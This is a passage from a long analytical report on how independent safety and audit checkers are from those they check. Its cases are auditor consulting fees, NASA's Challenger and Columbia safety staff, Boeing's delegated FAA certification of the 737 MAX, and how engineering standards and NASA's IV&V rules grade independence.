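Two accounting researchers, DeFond and Francis, wrote in 2005 that no evidence linked the consulting fees to Andersen's problems with the Enron audit, although many people had concluded that the fees bought Andersen's silence. The split between audit and consulting fees was not unusual either. In 2001, when US companies first had to disclose what they paid their auditors, more than 95% of a large sample also bought other services from them, and these services made up about half of the average company's bill. The Securities and Exchange Commission had previously relied on data that put the share of such clients at just over a quarter.

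The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, forbids audit firms from selling nine kinds of service, including bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. Under the Act, a committee of independent directors hires, pays and supervises the auditor, instead of the company's managers. The partner in charge of an audit must hand the client over after five years. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the audit firms and is funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers.

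These rules separate auditors from the client's managers much more than from the client itself, because the client still pays them. Like the Gujarat reform, the rules add supervision, but auditors are not assigned at random or paid from a common pool.

### Whether consulting fees impair auditors

Two studies from 2002 reached opposite conclusions about auditors' fees for nonaudit services. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used new disclosures from 3,074 companies. Companies that paid their auditors more for other services were more likely to report profits that met analysts' forecasts or beat them by a cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. A typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast was 8% higher in the quarter of companies with the highest share of such fees than in the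 quarter with the lowest. Companies that paid more for other services also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of the accounting estimates that a company's industry and circumstances don't explain. Both results suggest that managers were adjusting profits and that auditors let them, though neither result involves fraud.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied *going-concern opinions*, which are auditors' warnings that a company might not survive. They found no link between these warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed anything they could gain by giving in to clients.

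Both findings could be right, since DeAngelo's comparison depends on the chance of exposure, and outsiders can catch a lenient auditor more easily in one case than in the other. If an auditor gives no warning and the company fails a few months later, everyone can see the mistake. But a generous estimate that lifts profits by a cent a share is usually within the rules and seldom comes to light.

However, at least three later papers disputed the result of Frankel and colleagues, some using different methods. Francis, reviewing the literature in 2004, was suspicious of these replies. Leading accounting journals rarely publish replications or findings of no effect, and Francis believed that some academics sympathised with an accounting establishment that the original study had upset. If so, publication may have favoured papers that found no problem, just as it favoured sponsors in the drug trials.

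The dispute is also hard to settle because companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from those that don't. A company that is expanding or reorganising may need more advice and also make more unusual accounting estimates. None of these studies offers as clean a comparison as two raters grading the same bond. The measure itself is also disputed. Frankel and colleagues emphasised the share of fees from non-audit services, but an auditor afraid of losing a client would presumably care about total fees.

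Reviews that combine the research on non-audit services have found a small effect or none. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* found an overall correlation of 0.02 between high fees for these services and poorer reporting, which would explain about 0.04% of the variation between companies. Separate analyses still linked high fees to more adjustment of profits and fewer going-concern warnings. *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviewed 124 publications and found no clear evidence that non-audit services harm the actual quality of audits. Of the 14 studies it lists on whether auditors qualify their approval of the accounts, six linked high fees to worse audits, six found no difference, one found a weak improvement and one had mixed results.

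Some studies don't clearly support either side. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2011), in *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, used fee data from 1978 to 1980 and found better earnings quality where auditors also sold other services, perhaps because the extra work taught them about the client. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with higher fees for other services gave fewer going-concern warnings to distressed clients. *Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management in the Pre-SOX and Post-SOX Eras* found that companies whose fees for these services fell sharply after the US ban took effect in 2003 had larger accruals before it, but only accruals that lowered profits. If auditors had been giving in to pressure for higher profits, the larger accruals should have been ones that raised profits.

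Quick and colleagues found that investors and other readers usually trust an audit less when the auditor earns a lot from other services. That gives regulators a reason to limit fees for those services even if the audits are sound. The European Union caps them at 70% of the average audit fee over three years for listed companies, banks and similar businesses. The UK regulator told the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from their other work by June 2024.

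### When reputation restrains a paid checker

The consulting studies did not find the large, consistent effect that would be expected if fees always corrupted auditors. DeFond and colleagues proposed that fear of a scandal restrains auditors, and this is probably part of the reason. Factory auditors and the scientists who run a sponsor's trials have less to fear, because brands usually receive factory audits privately and the public cannot examine a drug trial that is never published.

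The scandal at one client, Enron, destroyed Andersen, a firm with thousands of others, so the penalty DeAngelo described was real and enormous. But the prospect of it did not stop Andersen's Enron auditors, who may have thought exposure unlikely or sincerely believed that the accounts were acceptable.

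## What the Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX investigations found

Official investigators looked closely at those responsible for checking safety, as well as the hardware, after the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. Accident investigators study a single failure, but they can demand emails, question witnesses and follow a warning from the engineer who raised it to the manager who stopped it. Researchers with thousands of audit records can measure how far results shift when the client pays, but they rarely see these exchanges.

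### Challenger: safety staff under the managers they checked

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. Marshall's project office answered to the Shuttle program office in Houston, which answered to NASA headquarters.

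On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall by teleconference that the O-rings might not seal in the cold weather expected the next morning. Marshall's managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Marshall did not pass the engineers' objections on to the program manager in Houston or to the headquarters official who gave the final approval.

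President Reagan appointed a commission under former secretary of state William Rogers to investigate. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* attributed Thiokol's reversal to the wish to accommodate a major customer. That customer, NASA, had a flight schedule to keep, so Thiokol's dependence on its contract gave it a reason to drop the warning.

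Nobody thought to invite safety staff to the teleconference, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative. The commission had heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

Many of those staff worked for the people they were checking. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, the launch site, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the Shuttle for flight. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

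This organisation missed a warning in the flight record. On the first nine flights, engineers found only one case of erosion or leaking gas at an O-ring in the type of joint that failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had at least one case. A likely cause was that NASA had raised the pressure of its leak test, which sometimes blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that if they had assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you".

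In April 1985 gas eroded an O-ring in another booster joint, at the nozzle, to a depth of 0.171 inches. Marshall had forecast 0.070 inches at worst. It placed a *launch constraint*, a formal notice of a problem serious enough to justify not launching, on the next six flights. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the program office in Houston, but it did not. The Marshall manager in charge of the boosters waived the constraint for each flight, so the same person could impose and lift it without the program office knowing.

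Paperwork also misled more senior managers. Since 1982, NASA had classed the joint that failed as having no backup, but most problem reports listed it as redundant, which implied that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. The problem-tracking system still listed the joint as redundant five weeks after the accident.

Bunn's remark suggests a shortage of people and attention more than suppression. Marshall's safety staff shrank as the flight rate rose, partly because NASA expected "routine" flights to need less checking. But managers at Thiokol and NASA already knew about the erosion and, in the commission's words, "came to accept" it as "an acceptable flight risk" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1986). A chart of the trend from Bunn's office would have gone first to a superior at a centre whose managers already held this view. Managerial separation would have mattered most if it had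 put the chart in front of someone outside the centre.

### Outsiders who did not examine the joint

Two groups outside Marshall's chain of command did not catch the problem before the accident. One was the safety office at Johnson Space Center. In 1983 its director, Martin Raines, submitted a change that ended Marshall's duty to report flight-safety problems and trends to the program office. Raines later said the old rules were unproductive once the Shuttle was in regular operation. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to the program's managers or to the Johnson safety office. The only copy that reached Johnson was addressed to an engineer in the flight control division.

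The other was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. By law, at most four of its nine members could come from NASA, and it had no responsibility for any programme's schedule. It investigated the Shuttle's landing gear, tyres, spare parts and booster nozzles, among many other things. But the commission found no sign that it had looked at the design of the booster joint or the joint's problems in flight.

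The panel's formal independence did not help, because the panel apparently never covered the faulty part. The commission did not blame the panel, whose remit was very broad. The commission spoke more warmly of a much less independent crew safety panel, made up of NASA engineers, project managers and astronauts, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 to study specific hazards and then lapsed. It thought the crew safety panel might have identified the kinds of problem that destroyed Challenger had it continued, though nobody can test this.

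### Columbia: safety staff who depended on the program

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the damage and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts.

The Rogers Commission had asked for a headquarters safety office, independent of the programmes, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA responded by announcing that it had created the office under an associate administrator who reported directly to the head of the agency. The office appeared managerially separate on the organisation chart, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) judged that it fell short of what the commission had meant, because the associate administrator had no direct authority over the safety staff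 at NASA's centres, who still depended on the programmes and centres for money.

NASA had several warnings of this problem before the Columbia accident. In 1990, government auditors called for it to fund its safety organisations centrally, but it never did. Programmes bought safety work from NASA centres, so a programme's budget determined how much checking it received. In 1999, another review team found that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002, a task force proposed a separate safety function that would hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

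Managerial separation had also broken down at Johnson. One person headed the Shuttle division of the centre's safety office, managed safety for the Shuttle program and represented the headquarters safety office at critical points. This person also ran the safety review before each launch, and so had to independently assess their own work.

Technical separation failed because the safety staff could not do their own detailed analyses. According to the board, they could either approve the program's engineering or argue in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". The board believed that cost and schedule could then easily influence safety discussions without anyone intending it.

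These weaknesses left nobody to challenge the program's view of the foam. Foam had struck the shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. After a large piece came off during a flight in October 2002, they cleared the next mission on reasoning that the chair of Columbia's Mission Management Team later called "lousy" in an email. Once Columbia was in orbit, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team asked for images of the wing. Program managers refused, so the team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that could have shown the damage.

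The team relied partly on Crater, a computer model that Boeing's engineers used to estimate damage. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could model. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and the program's risk assessment had predicted that the move would increase risk because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston group worked without guidance from California. The safety staff had no second model and provided no additional oversight.

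During Columbia's last flight, safety personnel sat with the Debris Assessment Team, in the room that evaluated problems during the flight, and on the Mission Management Team, but they were "largely silent" in all three. Seventeen years earlier, nobody had invited safety staff to the decisive meeting before the Challenger launch. Columbia's safety staff attended the meetings but had no analysis of their own to present. An independent reporting line would have made it safer for them to speak, but it would not have given them any information that the program's engineers lacked.

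Technical, managerial and financial independence failed together in the Columbia case because each failure made the others worse. The program funded the safety staff, who could not afford much analysis of their own. They therefore had no findings for anyone to suppress and had to accept the program's analysis, which overlooked the danger of foam. An objection without evidence was unlikely to prevail in a meeting.

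Independence would not have solved every problem. The people who worried most about the wing were engineers at Johnson and at NASA's Langley Research Center, and their emails never reached the Mission Management Team. Its members felt pressure to stay quiet on matters outside their specialism. The board blamed NASA's culture as much as its structure, and reorganising the agency would not by itself have changed how managers responded to dissent.

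### The independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a Technical Engineering Authority for the Shuttle. It would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, analyze hazards and trends, and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly with a part that does not meet the requirements. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

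Waivers were central because the Shuttle program had been granting its own. The Shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them flew with waivers. NASA had left more than 36% of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to the journalist Graham Warwick.

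The recommendation went beyond a stronger safety office. Managers can proceed despite a reviewer's objections, but they cannot fly without a required waiver that someone else controls. The authority was meant to improve all four steps, including the last, whether anyone acts on a report. The board took the idea largely from the US Navy's reactor programme, where the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety and managers separately control cost and schedule.

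The Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies the Air Force's rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best. Military and commercial launches had different budgets and used different mixes of rockets, and the failure rates appear to come from a briefing by the Aerospace Corporation itself. The Navy's record also reflects intensive training and long-serving leaders, both of which the board praised.

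NASA gave the new technical authority to its chief engineer. It soon began passing that authority through the directors of its centres to engineers based there, which kept decisions close to the work but brought them nearer to the organisations that develop the hardware. BTW Media, a news site, reports that an independent task group judged NASA to have met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that the board wanted completed before the next flight. Discovery flew in July 2005 and lost a large piece of foam from another part of the tank. The foam was still hard to understand, even with independent engineers, and NASA paused flights again to redesign that part.

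The Shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. Before the reform, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8%. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is 0.982^22, or about 67%, so a clean record was likely even if the reform had changed nothing.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must find that an airliner's design meets its safety rules before the plane can carry passengers. It does not have the staff to examine every drawing and test, so the law allows it to delegate much of the work. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of its own employees approves designs and tests on the FAA's behalf and an FAA office supervises the unit.

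According to *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022), in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, companies with this authorisation have routinely done more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft for several decades. The delegated employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people of similar skill. But Boeing pays them, and its managers decide their promotions. In the terms used in 1993, they resemble internal IV&V, with little managerial or financial separation, although their legal duty is to the regulator.

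### How the 737 MAX passed its checks

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

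The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports on an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records. It documents four occasions on which Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA failed to represent the agency's interests.

| Year | What the delegated employees knew or did | What happened next |
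|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay that the pilot considered "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | One agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | The committee found no evidence that this employee told the FAA |
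| 2016 | One questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and how faulty sensor data would affect it | Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | One knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work | The employee took no action to tell the FAA |

The 2016 case is the most informative because the employee had identified what later caused both crashes. Another delegated employee had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. These checkers had the expertise that Columbia's safety staff lacked, covered the right part of the aircraft and found the fault. The process failed when the warning stayed inside the company. Technical skill could not make up for the lack of managerial and financial separation.

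The committee acknowledged that not all of these cases broke FAA rules. Boeing had no duty to share the pilot's 10-second result, although federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the silence may have come from weak reporting requirements rather than fear. The 2013 case is harder to explain that way, because the meeting minutes recorded the wish to avoid a "greater certification and training impact".

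### A regulator that was independent on paper

The FAA was a separate organisation funded by Congress, so it had managerial and financial independence from Boeing, but it still missed the danger of MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, nearly two years after it certified the aircraft.

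The FAA's independence meant little because most of its information came from Boeing. FAA managers also sometimes sided with the company against their own specialists. On the 787, another Boeing airliner, they overruled experts who objected to a change to the plane's lightning protection.

A survey of the FAA's safety staff weakly supports this picture. Of those who answered, 49% believed the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought it delegated too much to industry, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report problems. According to Fox News, only a quarter of more than 7,000 employees responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond.

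Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is often prosecutorial. Its account of events draws heavily on Boeing's own emails and meeting notes, so it is more reliable than the report's judgments of the company. A draft FAA review in early 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the regulations on what it had to tell the agency about MCAS. The committee treated this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

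### Surveys of the delegated staff

Boeing surveyed its delegated employees in 2016, while it was certifying the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Later surveys covered similar problems.

| Survey | Who conducted it | Responses | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 people | 39% | 29% |
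| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| May 2022 | Integrity Lab, at Boeing's request | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

Of the respondents who reported pressure in 2016, four in five had experienced it more than once. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised to Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report it. If so, lack of information did not keep people quiet, and a better reporting procedure would do little for the 29% who worried about the consequences of using it.

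Bloomberg reported that the survey behind the 39% figure covered staff working on a range of airliners, not specifically the 737 MAX. The question was about "potential undue pressure", and an engineer who felt pressure may still have refused to approve anything unsafe.

Perceived interference fell by about two thirds between 2019 and 2022, but fear of retaliation fell by only about a third. Aviation Week warned against comparing the surveys directly because an outside firm ran the latest one and developed its questions with the FAA. In 2022, more people feared retaliation than reported interference, so some may have chosen not to report interference even to an outside firm.

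The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency's Employee Survey Records* (2020). When the FAA interviewed Boeing employees between May and July 2021, 35% raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence (Aviacionaldia, 2021). That year Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure on delegated staff at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

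### Changes to delegation since 2020

Congress passed a law in 2020 to strengthen the FAA's control over delegation. The FAA has since assigned an adviser to each delegated employee at Boeing, so that each has a direct contact at the agency. Boeing moved staff who do a lot of certification work into a group under managers with regulatory experience. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five.

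These changes let the employees bypass their managers but do not change who pays them. An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and the order of furloughs. The panel also found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture.

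A month before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused doorway had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. Gulf News reports that Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers that May, and that fewer than half of frontline manufacturing staff said schedule pressure had not lowered their team's standards. These workers were not delegated staff, but delegated staff work among them and face the same deadlines.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee tried to make a colleague with delegated authority approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the colleague had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The case shows that the pressure continued about three years after the law, and that the FAA could learn about it.

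Also in September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual new planes to fly, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA would issue them in alternate weeks. The arrangement resembles the Gujarat re-checks in that inspectors from outside the company regularly do the same job as those inside it and can compare results. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for another three years in 2025, and Boeing employees still do most of the certification work.

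### Limits of the accident evidence

Investigators know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. A NASA safety officer in 2002 had more than 4,000 critical components to worry about, and foam had never destroyed a shuttle. The O-ring data stood out to Bunn after the accident, when everyone knew to look at it. For this reason, the Rogers Commission did not want to blame the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel for an accident that looked probable only in hindsight.

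Some of the evidence does not have this weakness. The auditors' report of 1990 and the reviews of 1999 and 2002 criticised the lack of independence among NASA's safety staff before Columbia was lost, and Boeing's engineers wrote down their doubts about MCAS before either crash. But in 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded that a new Shuttle contract, which moved much of the safety work to a private contractor, had not created unacceptable risks. Investigators give more attention to the reviewers who turned out to be right.

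Accidents are also a selected sample. If nine in ten programmes had dependent safety staff, about nine in ten accidents would happen in such programmes even if dependence made no difference. The Shuttle flew 87 successful missions between Challenger and Columbia with the weaknesses that the Columbia board described. US manufacturers certified other airliners through delegation during decades when flying became much safer. To estimate how much dependence raises the risk, researchers would need to compare similar programmes with dependent and independent checkers, including those that had no accident. None of the three investigations did this systematically, though the Columbia board compared NASA with three organisations chosen for their good safety records.

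The internal records can show how a particular warning got lost, which is strong evidence that the mechanism exists. They cannot show how often the same mechanism operates without causing harm, or how often dependent checkers speak up and someone listens, because commissions do not investigate flights that land safely.

The investigators were not entirely independent of one another, either. The Columbia board built on the Rogers Commission's findings and consulted the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had written a book about the Challenger decision. Nancy Leveson, whose 1993 committee had defined the three separations, spoke at the board's forum on safety. The investigators' agreement that NASA needed independent checkers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had started from different assumptions.

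## How engineering standards grade independence, and what it costs

Engineers planning a new system have to decide how far to separate the checkers from the developers. Full separation for every lift controller and car headlamp would be unaffordable, so most safety standards require more separation as the possible harm grows. The standards use different measures of separation, and most barely cover who controls the money.

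### From an independent person to an independent organisation

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Engineers give each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how much it has to reduce a risk. If a function is rarely used, it must work at least nine times out of ten when needed at SIL 1, and at least 9,999 times out of 10,000 at SIL 4.

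An assessor then judges whether the function achieves its level. Yokogawa, a company that makes safety systems, reproduces the standard's minimum requirements for the assessor's independence in *Functional Safety Assessments*.

| Level | Least independent assessor allowed | Assessor preferred in harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
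| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | |

Cases are harder when the design is complex or novel, or when the company has little experience of similar systems. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government guide that adapts the standard for mines, defines an independent person as someone with no direct responsibility for the phase of work under assessment, so a colleague who worked on another phase could qualify. An independent organisation must be separate "by management and other resources".

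That organisation can be part of the same company. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* explains that a large manufacturer can use one of its own units if that unit has separate management and resources, whereas a small company may have to hire outsiders even for the lower levels. The developer can also choose and pay the assessor, so an outside firm may have the same reason to please its client as the financial auditors DeAngelo describes.

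IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), a draft of its fourth part, adds definitions for levels of independence. The publisher's description of Smith and Simpson's *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook* mentions stronger requirements for independence. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

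### Cars, aircraft and nuclear plants

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, rates hazards from A to D by how badly they could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. 42how, an automotive website, sets out the four levels of independence in the 2018 edition. At I0 a check is advisable, and if the company does one, someone other than the author must do it. At I1 this check is compulsory. At I2 the checker must belong to another team and have a different direct manager. At I3 the checker must come from a department or organisation that is independent in management, resources and authority to release the product. The overall safety assessment needs I2 for hazards rated C and I3 for those rated D.

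The I2 rule addresses the pressure that Boeing's delegated staff reported, because the manager with the deadline no longer writes the checker's appraisal. That manager and the checker's own manager may still report to the same person.

For airliner software, regulators accept a standard called DO-178C, published in 2011. Its strictest level, A, covers software whose failure could cause a crash. Developers must meet 71 objectives at that level, 30 of them with independence. At level B the figures are 69 and 18, and at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, they are 26 and 2. Independence means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. The verifier can be a close colleague of the developer. Such a check should catch many slips, but the experiments on separately written programs suggest that it will catch fewer shared misconceptions.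 Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to ensure that developers correct problems.

The US nuclear rule, Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations, dates from 1970 and concentrates on managerial separation. Quality assurance staff must report to managers at a level that gives them enough authority and organisational freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". People other than the original designers must verify a design, though they may work for the same organisation. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center would have had trouble meeting this rule before the Challenger accident.

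| Standard | Highest level | Main requirement at that level | Separation it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | Assessor from an organisation with separate management and resources | Financial: the developer can hire and pay the assessor |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards rated D (I3) | Assessor from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and release authority | Financial, in part: one company can own both departments |
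| DO-178C | Level A | A different person, or a tool, verifies 30 of 71 objectives | Managerial (for verifiers) and financial |
| US nuclear rule | No levels | Quality staff with organisational freedom and protection from cost and schedule pressure | Financial, and most of technical: a different person is enough |

Leveson's committee wanted the checkers' budget to sit outside the company that builds or runs the system, but none of the four standards does this. One likely reason is that the committee was advising a government agency, which can fund checkers from another part of its budget. A car maker has no such outside body. The four standards also define independence by who the checkers are and where they work, not by whether they use separate tools.

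### Who decides the level

A graded standard gives whoever sets the grade some control over how the work is checked. Under IEC 61508, the project's own risk analysis produces the safety integrity level (SIL), and the SIL determines how independent the assessor must be. If engineers rate a function SIL 2 when it should be SIL 3, one independent person may assess it, and that person has to notice the mistake in the rating.

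A lower level means less work and a cheaper assessment, which creates an incentive to rate low. The three Shuttle hazard reports whose ratings fell to the lowest level may be an example, though it is not clear that cost was the motive.

ISO 26262 handles this problem well by requiring someone with I3 independence to review the hazard analysis that produces the ratings, however low the ratings turn out to be. IEC 61508 relies more on good practice. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) describes an assessment before detailed design starts that reviews how the project set its SILs. But according to Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, early assessments are recommended but not required for process plants such as refineries, where the single assessment required before start-up comes after installation. By then a mistaken SIL is expensive to correct.

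### NASA's rule for IV&V

Unlike these four standards, NASA's current rule on IV&V names all three separations. SWE-141, in the agency's software engineering rules (NPR 7150.2), requires program managers to ensure that certain projects have IV&V.

| Project | When it must have IV&V |
|---|---|
| Category 1: carries astronauts, costs more than $1 billion over its life, or contains a lot of radioactive material | Always |
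| Category 2: costs between $250 million and $1 billion, or less if it has high priority | If its payload is in class A or B, the classes with the least tolerance for risk |
| Any other project | If the head of its mission directorate selects it |

The work begins around Key Decision Point A, when NASA decides whether an early study deserves further funding. The criteria grew out of advice from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 2012. The panel wanted NASA to set a level of criticality above which a project either had funding for IV&V or had a named official accept the risk in writing.

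NASA's Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility does the IV&V unless the agency approves another provider. Its analysts report through a separate chain of command, and *SWE-223*, NASA's handbook page on exemptions, states that the project's budget does not fund them. An advisory board reviews the amount of IV&V every year against what the agency can afford.

The handbook also states that the analysts decide for themselves what to examine and how, yet it has them "negotiate" their plan with the project. Some negotiation is unavoidable, because the analysts need the project's documents and have to fit its schedule, but it gives the project a say in what they cover.

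The central budget can run out, and a project that meets the criteria but gets no IV&V from it must either pay for its own or obtain a waiver. If the project pays, the checkers lose most of their financial independence, because the managers they are examining control their income. This is still better than the Shuttle's arrangement with Intermetrics, because the facility's staff answer to their own superiors. But a project short of money could presumably buy less checking.

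If the project asks for a waiver, it must explain in writing which risks will go unchecked. The advisory board reviews the request, and NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance makes the final decision. A waiver removes the checks, but someone with no delivery date to meet has to approve it. The waiver route therefore protects managerial independence better than the paying route, although the paying route finds more faults.

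### The change in revision D

Before revision D of the rules, NASA's safety chief could select further projects for IV&V. Revision D gives that power to the associate administrator of each mission directorate, the part of NASA that runs a group of missions. The handbook's revision history confirms the change. The handbook argues that the directorate can identify unusual risks that the categories miss, such as an experimental design on a small mission.

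Nothing changed for the largest projects, which qualify automatically. For smaller ones, an official who also answers for the missions' costs and schedules now decides whether to bring in checkers. This weakens managerial independence at coverage, the first of the four steps. The analysts can still report freely on any project they examine, but they may never examine some of the projects that worry the safety chief.

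The directorate also affects which mid-sized projects automatically require IV&V. According to an earlier version of the NASA page, the directorate has discretion over how much weight to give each consideration when classifying a payload. A $600 million project must have IV&V if its payload is class B, but not if it is class C.

There are reasons not to make too much of this. Directorate heads are senior to the project managers and would suffer from a failed mission, so they have a motive to choose well. The safety chief also decides every request for an exemption, a power that revision D made a numbered requirement for the first time. The safety chief can therefore keep a project in the scheme but has lost the clear power to bring one in. That loss is slightly uncertain, because the requirement names only the directorate, but the guidance on exemptions still lists the safety chief among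 those who may require IV&V for some projects outside the criteria.

### What separation costs

Florence (2012), an engineer at the MITRE Corporation, warned in the conference talk *Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V)* that checking a complex, critical system can cost as much as developing it. Florence had worked on such a case, the targeting software for a nuclear warhead. A second contractor built its own simulation of the flight and tested every branch, input and output of the code, often at the level of machine instructions. Testing alone took 12 testers and a manager two years, or about 26 person-years. The testers found several faults that could have affected nuclear safety.

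Most independent checking is much cheaper. Intermetrics' work on the Shuttle cost about 3% of the software budget. Lundteigen reports that one or two people typically carry out an assessment under IEC 61508, spending a few days preparing and another day or two on site, and that they spot-check the main documents. A standard can therefore require an assessor from a wholly separate organisation without ensuring much scrutiny. In terms of the four steps, the assessor may be very likely to report any fault they find but unlikely to look at the part that contains it.

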